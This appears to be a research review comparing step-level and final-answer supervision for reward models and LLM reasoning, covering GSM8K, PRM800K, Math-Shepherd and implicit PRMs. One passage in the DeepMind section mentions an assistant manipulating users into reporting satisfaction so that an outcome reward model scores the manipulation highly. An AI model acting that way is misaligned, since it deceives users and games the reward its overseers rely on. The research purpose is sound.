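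*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) also found that reasoning improved after training on final answers. It used GPT-4o to label errors in a model's reasoning before and after training, and the reasoning became more coherent on questions the trained model answered correctly. It counts all reasoning behind a wrong answer as invalid, so its measure cannot show whether the correct parts of failed attempts changed.

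Both studies compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so they don't show whether step labels would have improved the reasoning more. Testing that would require training a second model on step labels under the same conditions.

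## Controlled experiments: human step labels against final-answer labels

To test whether step labels improve reasoning more than final-answer labels do, researchers have to train otherwise similar models on each kind. DeepMind made this comparison with human step labels in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, and their results seemed to conflict. Current models solve nearly all of the problems involved, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between labels are still informative.

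### School maths problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on the school math problems in GSM8K. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate full human-written solutions to 7,118 problems. For outcome supervision, they showed it five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on those with the right answer, over several rounds.

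They also trained two reward models to choose among 96 solutions at test time. The ORM learned from final answers. For the PRM, annotators read 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with a reference solution to consult, and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and all others as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels.

In the table, final-answer error is the share of test problems the model answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. Two raters judged this on 200 solutions per model. The lower figure in brackets includes only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the upper figure includes those in which at least one did.

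| Model trained on | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Solutions the ORM scored highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |

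Without a reward model, the two kinds of supervision gave almost the same final-answer error, although a final answer takes one to four tokens to write and a full solution takes hundreds. But the model trained on final answers made far more trace errors. In one problem, it had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get 12, the right answer.

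The raters often disagreed about such errors. They gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen trace errors, and judged one of them to be a correct solution that an annotator had rejected because of a blank line. The ranges in the table overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. However, the model trained on final answers did worse than the one trained on human-written solutions whether we count only the errors that both raters found (7.9% against 4.8%) or all the errors that either rater found (31.7% against 18.0%).

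Human-written solutions also show a model how to phrase and lay out an argument, so this gap does not isolate the effect of the label unit. The two reward models are a closer comparison because both chose among solutions from the same model. Their trace errors of 4.4% and 3.5% amount to about nine and seven solutions out of 200, a difference too small to mean much. The PRM also started as a copy of the trained ORM, so it learned from both kinds of label.

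### What the ORM learned about steps

Uesato and colleagues were surprised by how well the ORM judged steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

If a six-step solution goes wrong at step four, the final-answer label is "incorrect" for all six steps, while the human labels are "correct" for the first three. Some of the ORM's disagreement with its own labels is unavoidable, because its predictions for the first three steps cannot take the later mistake into account. But Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern at the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if the answer is right and the working is wrong. In those cases, the ORM's predictions tended to match the human labels.

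They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. This fits the theory of independent errors, in which a kind of step that usually leads to failure gets a low score even when it occasionally leads to success. It may also explain why the last model in the table had a trace error of only 5.5%. That model was trained on the solutions the ORM scored highest, instead of every solution with a right answer, and needed no human step labels.

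Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction. An ORM trained on those reports would learn to score manipulation highly. The condition also holds less reliably in harder maths, where trace errors are more common.

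### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used competition problems from MATH and models built on GPT-4. They compared an ORM and a PRM by best-of-N, checking the final answer of the solution that each scored highest. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. They knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards its method. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong answer but that the latest version of the PRM rated highly. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions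 were correct, although 73% of the labelled steps were.

Labellers stopped at the first wrong step, which simplified the comparison with outcome labels. Step labels then gave the same information as a single "correct" label for a solution without errors, and added only the position of the first error for a flawed one.

The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly favours short solutions: if each step scores 0.98, a ten-step solution gets 0.82 and a 20-step solution gets 0.67. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, or 77.6% when the lowest step score replaced the product. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%,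 the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

These results do not show how much of the PRM's lead came from its step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of 100 random solutions to each problem, while the PRM's consisted mainly of solutions chosen because an earlier PRM had mistakenly scored them highly. In a separate experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient. Training the ORM only on the chosen solutions would also have been unfair, since nearly all of them were wrong.

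### One dataset, three kinds of label

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the steps, counting a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The table shows the labels for three five-step solutions, assuming that the large PRM labels every step correctly.

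| Solution | Final-answer check | Large PRM, whole solution | Large PRM, each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps sound, right answer | Pass | Pass | All five correct |
| Step 3 wrong, right answer | Pass | Fail | Correct, correct, wrong |
| Step 3 wrong, wrong answer | Fail | Fail | Correct, correct, wrong |

A solution with a trace error passes the final-answer check but is marked wrong by the PRM's whole-solution label, so comparing reward models trained on these two kinds of label measures the value of removing false passes. Step labels mark the same solutions wrong as whole-solution labels do, but also show where the error is. Comparing models trained on those two kinds of label therefore measures the value of locating the error.

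Both helped. Reward models trained on whole-solution labels from the PRM were noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks, and those trained on step labels were better still, at every dataset size. This is the clearest evidence from either study that knowing where an error occurs is useful even when only the final answer matters.

The large PRM's labels had errors, though. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colours of ball. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. One solution overlooked that Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, and answered 1/6 instead of 1/3. The large PRM accepted every step, but a final-answer check would have caught the mistake. The benefit of the PRM's whole-solution labels is therefore net of any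 harm from errors like this one. Labels from a related model may also be easier for a small model to learn than human labels, which are less consistent.

Lightman and colleagues considered the PRM's whole-solution label the fairer example of outcome supervision because they believed MATH has unusually many false passes. But a developer who relies on automatic checks has only the final-answer labels, and *ProcessBench* later found higher rates of false passes on olympiad problems than on MATH. The final-answer check therefore looks like the more realistic baseline for training on hard maths, and step labels have a larger advantage over it than over the whole-solution label.

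### Reconciling the two studies

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the amount of data. In their small experiment, a few solutions with step labels were about as useful as many with outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions but trained their ORM on 96 solutions to each problem, so one would expect similar results. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the DeepMind PRM began as a copy of the ORM and may have performed similarly only because 1,560 solutions were too few to change it much.

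Problem difficulty probably matters too, since a failure provides little information when most solutions fail. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because when Lightman and colleagues split the MATH problems into five difficulty levels, the PRM outperformed the ORM at every level. On the easiest problems, the ORM even got slightly worse as it had more solutions to choose from, since a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that it ranked first.

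The studies also measured different things. Only Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. The 78.2% figure shows that step labels helped a reward model find correct answers, but it doesn't show that the reasoning behind them was sound.

### Fourteen subjects

Both studies were about maths. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared ORMs and PRMs in 14 subjects, including law, health, history and engineering. For each kind, they trained one version that returns a score directly and another that writes a critique of the solution before giving its verdict.

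They began with maths, using PRM800K's human labels and giving the ORM only one label per solution, for whether all its steps were correct. Lightman and colleagues' small experiment made the same comparison between whole-solution and step labels, and the versions that only return a score gave the same result. The PRM chose right answers more often, so training on the error's location helped. But among the versions that write critiques, the ORM was slightly ahead.

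For the other subjects, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with ten answer options each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 16 solutions.

| Solutions written by | Majority vote | ORM, score only | PRM, score only | ORM with critique | PRM with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
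| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The score-only versions were about equal, and the ORM with critiques was best for every model. Lee and colleagues conclude that finer supervision is not always better. The conclusion holds for the reward models they built, but the experiment changed the quality of the step labels as well as the subject. No human step labels existed for these questions, so a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labeled the steps. It was told to reject steps that were false, hard to verify or off-topic, or that led to a dead end. The outcome labels came from the answer key.

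When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the score-only PRM got much worse. In the 14 subjects, replacing about 60% of the step labels with ones from another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the score-only PRM from 65.6% to 66.6% with 16 solutions per question, compared with 65.4% for the ORM. These differences are small, but they suggest that label quality accounts for some of the tie. The PRM with critiques also lost much of its training data, because Lee and colleagues kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the step labels. Long solutions offer more chances to disagree, so this filter removed many of them. Critiques remained for only 28% of the training solutions, against 51% for the ORM.

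They also argue that PRMs are inherently worse at judging long solutions. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, it rejects at least one step in 18% of sound ten-step solutions and in 64% of sound 50-step solutions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of a PRM that multiplies its step scores grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit. But they assume that the ORM's error has a limit that does not depend on length, so the proof does not show that ORMs handle long solutions better. In the experiments, PRMs did get worse relative to ORMs as solutions got longer. But across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and a method's gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the PRM with critiques and only −0.06 for the score-only PRM.

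The scoring also favours ORMs. Lee and colleagues examined the *ProcessBench* solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, which make up 15.3% of the set. They call these "aha" solutions because they take the model to have recovered from its mistake, and they report that PRMs did particularly badly on them. But the test counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the correctness of the final answer, so a PRM that detected the wrong step and rejected the solution was marked wrong. Larger PRMs did worse on these solutions than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were better at detecting errors, which would be an improvement for anyone who wants sound reasoning.

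But the ORMs' scores depended on the steps as well as the answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced the steps in these solutions with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply. In the DeepMind experiment, too, reward models trained without step labels depended on the steps.

### Learning to find errors from outcome labels

Later studies tested whether outcome labels alone could produce a good judge of steps. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an ORM that also scores each step by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under a reference model. Adding step labels did not improve its results on MATH, but those labels were inferred from final answers, so the test provides little evidence about human labels.

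Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that such scores were poor at locating errors. Their own version of Yuan and colleagues' method, trained on 197,000 solutions, scored 41.5 on *ProcessBench*, where a judge must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none.

They instead trained a judge to reason in writing, then label each step and predict whether the whole solution was correct. Its reward depended only on that last prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5, but it used an older base model and did not write out its reasoning, so this was not a controlled comparison of labels. In a test on a related model, outcome training raised the step score by 13.9 points when the judge reasoned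 first, but by only 0.7 when it labelled immediately.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much information the judge's written reasoning Z adds about the true step labels Y, beyond R, the judge's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D at that point, and H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty for its final error rate Pₑ. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the judge starts with one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss, and ends up right 90% of the time, so H_b(Pₑ) is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels would leave 0.2 bits, the reasoning must add at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

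Trace errors increase the last term because they make the outcome depend less on whether the steps are correct. If that term rose to 0.6 bits in this example, the inequality would guarantee nothing. Even a positive bound does not guarantee that the judge can locate an error, since knowing only that some step is wrong also counts as information about the step labels. The evidence that the judge can locate errors comes from the experiments.

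The method was weaker on agent tasks, where a failure may come from something the agent never did. Training raised the average accuracy at finding the first bad action by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, to between 45% and 49%. The method also worked less well when Fan and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its predictions of the outcome kept improving while its step judgements peaked early and then got worse, apparently because it had learned to predict failure without finding the error.

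### Tests without human raters

Raters disagreed with each other in the DeepMind study, which was a weakness. Two studies from 2026 avoided this problem by checking steps with a program. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, because an engine can check a model's claims about a position. They first taught Qwen3-8B to discuss several candidate moves in a fixed format, giving the likely continuation and the chance of winning for each. They then trained one copy with rewards only for the best move and another with additional rewards for accurate claims.

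| | Before rewards | Best move only | Best move and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in claimed chance of winning | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Chose the move it had rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

As in the DeepMind study, the two kinds of supervision led to similar final answers but very different reasoning. After training that rewarded only its moves, the model reasoned worse than before, and in over a quarter of positions it chose a move other than the one its analysis favoured. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where rewarding only the answer improved accuracy but made the intermediate arithmetic worse.

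Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, got a different result on GSM8K with a much smaller model of half a billion parameters. The model answered 63.7% of questions correctly when trained on step rewards, compared with 53.8% when trained on final-answer rewards. According to the abstract, step rewards also led to more valid reasoning, but in the paper's own results on 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions from the model trained purely on step rewards were logically well formed, compared with 40% for final-answer rewards and 60% for a mixture weighted nine to one towards steps.

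With 45 questions, the gap between 22% and 40% is eight solutions, so it could be partly chance. Another possible explanation is the reward rule, which counted a step as correct if its number matched a calculation in the reference solution, whatever the surrounding text said. The face-mask solution would have earned full marks under this rule, because 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are the right calculations. Uesato and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut for labelling steps in 2022, and the resulting reward model chose wrong answers 15.9% of the time, against 14.1% for the one trained on human labels.

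## Controlled experiments: step labels inferred from final answers

People made about 800,000 judgements to label the steps in PRM800K. Checking final answers takes much less work, so researchers have tried to infer step labels from them. *FreePRM* (2025) uses the simplest method, copying the final answer's label onto every step. By the ten-step arithmetic, most of the steps this method labels incorrect would be correct. To soften the effect of copied labels that look wrong, FreePRM's model can put some probability on a third "buffer" option. Other methods try to be more selective.

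### Rollouts from every step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known method in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a step, they cut the solution off after that step and had another model, the completer, finish it eight times. A program then checked the eight final answers. Under hard labelling, the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. Under soft labelling, its label is the share of completions that do. If three of the eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

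The method takes 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution, and Yuan and colleagues estimated that collecting such labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs less computation because it searches only for the first error. It starts rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If any succeed, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. In the paper's example, 25% of rollouts succeed from step 4, 50% from step 6 and none from step 7, so step 7 is the first error. For an eight-step solution with eight rollouts per test, the search takes 24 rollouts instead of 64.

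OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and reuses them. It prioritizes wrong answers that began from a promising point, much as Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers convincing wrong solutions. Luo and colleagues used it to collect 1.5 million step labels.

### When rollouts give the wrong label

Rollouts measure the chance of reaching the correct final answer, which can be high even after a wrong step. Wang, Li and colleagues include a solution with such a step as an example of their PRM working well. The problem asks for the 13th term of an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between consecutive terms. The PRM gave this step a score of 0.85, although the correct sum is 108 + 15d. A rollout can still reach the right answer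 if it calculates the sum of seven terms by adding the seventh term, 18 + 6d, to the wrong sum. Setting the two sums equal then gives 18 + 6d = 0, so d = −3 and the 13th term is −18.

The opposite error occurs when the completer is weak. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it from there only 5% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the step gets the label "wrong". With 64 rollouts, this happens only 4% of the time. But a wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time would get the label "correct" 34% of the time with eight rollouts and 96% of the time with 64. Extra rollouts estimate the chance of success more precisely, but cannot separate a correct step from a wrong one when that chance is the same for both.

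Binary search can make such an error worse. Luo and colleagues assume that rollouts never give a false result. If the first mistake is at step 3 but one rollout from step 4 still reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the later steps and can no longer find the mistake.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels for 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. With four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels matched the human labels. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which the researchers attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. Larger completers gave more accurate labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the questions gave much less accurate ones. We should therefore expect lower accuracy on new or harder problems.

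The PRM trained on these labels still outperformed an ORM. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, and the PRM chose a correct one for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for the ORM. It also did better than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this second advantage to their larger dataset and to differences between the PRM800K solutions, which GPT-4 wrote, and those in the test.

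### Rollouts, judges and people

About a year later, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that rollout labels were much less useful for locating errors. They trained PRMs from the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources, then tested how well each PRM chose among eight solutions and found the first error in *ProcessBench* solutions. The *ProcessBench* score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting sound ones.

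| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Only the second and third rows use the same solutions, so they give the cleanest comparison. A language model that read each step produced better labels than rollouts did. The human labels did best at locating errors despite the smaller dataset, although some of that advantage may come from the solutions in PRM800K.

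The PRM trained on the new rollout labels did well on easy problems, with the highest F1 of the four on GSM8K (74.0). On harder problems, it rejected many sound solutions. It accepted 91% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 41% on OlympiadBench, where the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. One would expect this if the completer often failed after correct steps.

For the same reason, the threshold for calling a step wrong matters. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one, two or up to seven of the eight rollouts to succeed, and each increase made the PRM worse. The best rule called a step wrong only if all eight failed.

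They then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error, which they call consensus filtering. A PRM trained on the remaining 40% or so of the data located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels. Hard labels also became clearly better than soft ones after filtering. Soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which blurs the difference between correct and wrong steps.

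With more data, consensus filtering produced a seven-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for human labels, so human labels are not an upper limit. But this result does not show how well a PRM can learn from final answers alone, because the judge added information by reading the steps.

### Why best-of-N favours judging outcomes

The table's two test columns rank the last three sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are only about a point, and a majority vote scored 66.2, more than any of the four PRMs. Still, best-of-N testing has a built-in bias because it checks only the final answer of the chosen solution. Suppose one of eight solutions has the right answer but contains a wrong step, and the other seven have wrong answers. A PRM that detects the wrong step may choose one of the other seven and be marked wrong.

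In *ProcessBench*, 259 solutions to Omni-MATH problems reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the first error in three of them (about 1%), while one trained on PRM800K did so in 73 (28%). Missing these errors would have helped a PRM in a best-of-N test, which checks only the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the final answer then largely determines which solution is selected. They attribute the low final-step scores to developers optimising PRMs for best-of-N. Rollout labels could also explain the scores, at least for PRMs trained on them. Once the answer is written, there is nothing left to complete, so the final step's rollout label is the outcome label.

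Multiplying step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but not if it is the probability of eventual success. Suppose a correct solution has scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, because the problem looked hard at first, and a doubtful one has 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The products are 0.18 and 0.22, so the doubtful solution ranks higher, whereas using only the last score would pick the correct one. In the experiments, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judge.

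### Implicit PRMs

Implicit PRMs avoid rollouts altogether. Yuan and colleagues define the reward for a whole solution y as

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained would write the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises r(y) for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the logarithm splits into one term per step. Each term serves as that step's score. A step that the trained model finds twice as likely as the reference model does gets β log 2.

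Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the scores up to step t, which they call qₜ, satisfies

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where E averages over the ways the reference model might finish the solution. This puts qₜ between the average reward of those continuations, which corresponds to a soft rollout label, and the highest reward, which corresponds to a hard one. If half the continuations would earn 1 and half 0, then with β at 0.05, the value they used, qₜ would be about 0.97.

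The equation guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the model's scores for whole solutions, not that either set of scores is accurate. It holds for any pair of language models, even before training, because it follows from probabilities adding up to one. The rewards in it are the model's own scores rather than the true results.

In best-of-N tests on MATH, Yuan and colleagues' implicit PRMs beat their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. The ranking reversed in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, where Jia and colleagues trained both kinds of PRM on the Math-Shepherd solutions using a different base model. Averaged over three models that wrote the test solutions, best-of-N accuracy was 49.6% for the implicit PRM, 53.8% for the PRM trained on rollout labels and 50.2% for a majority vote. On *ProcessBench*, however, the implicit PRM scored 32.5 and the rollout-trained PRM scored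 27.8.

Jia and colleagues object that summing step scores spreads the credit evenly. If a solution fails, training pushes down the scores of all its steps with equal force, whichever step was wrong. Comparisons across many solutions can still separate good steps from bad ones, as in the theory of independent errors.

A further criticism is that implicit reward models are sensitive to wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text. Both kinds were trained on the same preferences between whole responses, but the implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses. According to the paper's analysis, this is because raising the implicit reward of one response may not change, or may even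 lower, the reward of another with the same meaning but different words.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. In one experiment, models had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time, slightly more than the explicit one, but wrote no correct routes itself. The researchers did not test step scores, and implicit models matched or beat explicit ones when the subject changed to maths or code, so the results are a reason for caution about implicit PRMs rather than direct evidence against them.

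More direct evidence comes from beam search, where a reward model scores partial solutions and only the best are extended. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that implicit PRMs gave the worst results in most of their tests. With 100 candidates per MATH problem, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% when guided by an implicit PRM and 60.7% when guided by an ORM. They propose a reward model that estimates h(t), the chance that step t puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. A solution's chance of success is then the product of 1 − h(t) over its steps, which ties the step scores to the outcome. Guidance from this reward model raised the result to 64.1%, but it also needs a label marking the first error, which in these experiments came from Math-Shepherd's rollouts.

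### Learning from prefixes

Jia and colleagues treat the problem as multiple-instance learning. Each bag is a solution, and each instance is a prefix, meaning the question and all the steps up to some point. A prefix is positive if it contains an error anywhere. Prefixes provide the context needed to judge a line such as "so x = 4", which is neither correct nor incorrect on its own. But they also make the instances highly dependent, because once one prefix is positive, every longer one is too, and the last prefix always has the same label as the whole solution.

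Max pooling gave meaningful scores only at the last step because its loss depends only on the highest predicted score. Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong at step 2, so the true prefix labels are 0, 1, 1 and 1. A model that predicts 0, 0, 0 and 1 has the same maximum and therefore no loss. It only has to learn to classify complete solutions, as an ORM does. In the experiment, the model's *ProcessBench* score on MATH problems improved at first and then collapsed.

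Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average. If pₜ is the predicted error probability for prefix t, the prediction for the whole solution is

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight. The constant α, called the temperature, controls how much more. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as α grows, it approaches a plain average. The table shows the predicted chance of failure for the four-step example.

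| Predicted prefix labels | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the end flagged) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (true labels) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything flagged) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the solution failed, training pushes the prediction towards 1. At α = 1, a model that flags only the end has a large loss and must flag earlier prefixes to reduce it. Flagging the sound first step reduces the loss further, and only solutions that pass and have similar first steps discourage this. A lower temperature nearly removes the incentive to flag the sound step, but it also removes most of the incentive to flag anything before the final step.

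Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels give the lowest expected loss if the temperature is low enough. The proof assumes that every kind of sound prefix also appears in passing solutions, and not too rarely compared with failed ones. It does not establish how low the temperature must be. In the main experiments they used α = 1 because it gave the best result on the MATH part of *ProcessBench*.

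The table shows average *ProcessBench* F1 for PRMs trained on two base models. All the methods used maths problems from the Math-Shepherd dataset. SCAN corrects noise in rollout labels, and PQM learns to rank steps instead of classifying them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted pooling | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| Implicit PRM | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 25.3 |
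| SCAN | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 27.8 | 21.8 |

Choosing the temperature on part of the test probably helped the new method, although Jia and colleagues also used the MATH part to set decision thresholds for PQM, OmegaPRM and the implicit PRM. Without the MATH part, the new method's lead over PQM on the larger model falls from about two points to about one (37.3 against 36.2). The result on the smaller model is more convincing because they kept the temperature chosen for the larger one, and the new method still leads the implicit PRM by 36.0 to 29.8 without the MATH part.

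The method also assumes that a solution passes only if every step is correct. When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, training lowers the error scores of all its prefixes, including those that contain the error. To test the effect, Jia and colleagues built a cleaner dataset from PRM800K, labelling a whole solution "wrong" if people had found an error in it. They then replaced up to 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones, still labelled "correct". F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This small drop is reassuring about random mislabelling, but the test does not reproduce an invalid shortcut that gives the right answer every time.

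Jia and colleagues acknowledge that PRMs trained on human step labels still do better. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 and theirs scored 40.2, with the same seven-billion-parameter base model but different training solutions. On their clean dataset, where only the label unit changed, weighted pooling nearly matched step labels. On questions from 14 subjects, again with whole-solution labels derived from step labels, weighted pooling scored 46.0 and step labels scored 49.5. Much of the gap between 56.5 and 40.2 may therefore come from the data and from final answers that don't reflect whether the steps are correct, and a smaller part from not knowing where the errors are.

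### A judge rewarded only for its verdict

Fan and colleagues' reasoning judge also learned from outcomes alone. Their method, TIPS, rewards the judge for a correct verdict on the final answer, and GRPO applies that reward to the whole response, including the step labels. The judge's training has a granularity mismatch, because a response with one wrong step label still gets the full reward if its verdict is correct. The method depends on careful checking leading to correct verdicts more often than careless checking does.

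It also avoids one weakness of pooling. The judge's verdict covers only the final answer and isn't computed from the step labels, so the judge can mark a step wrong, predict that the final answer is right, and still earn the reward.

The *ProcessBench* score of 85.2 came from a base model that reasons at length. TIPS improved a version of the same size that reasons less from 63.8 to 77.7. When Fan and colleagues instead trained that version on SCAN's corrected rollout labels, it scored 61.7, slightly below its 63.8 as an untrained judge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 as untrained judges. These models therefore already had much of the ability to check steps, and TIPS strengthened it.

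One possible explanation is that the training simply made the model better at maths. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained another copy of the 63.8-point model to solve problems, again rewarding only right answers. It did better than the TIPS model on two competitions but scored 62.8 on *ProcessBench*. A much larger model solved more problems than the best TIPS judge but was worse at locating errors, scoring 80.3 against 85.2. Solving problems and finding errors appear to be partly separate skills.

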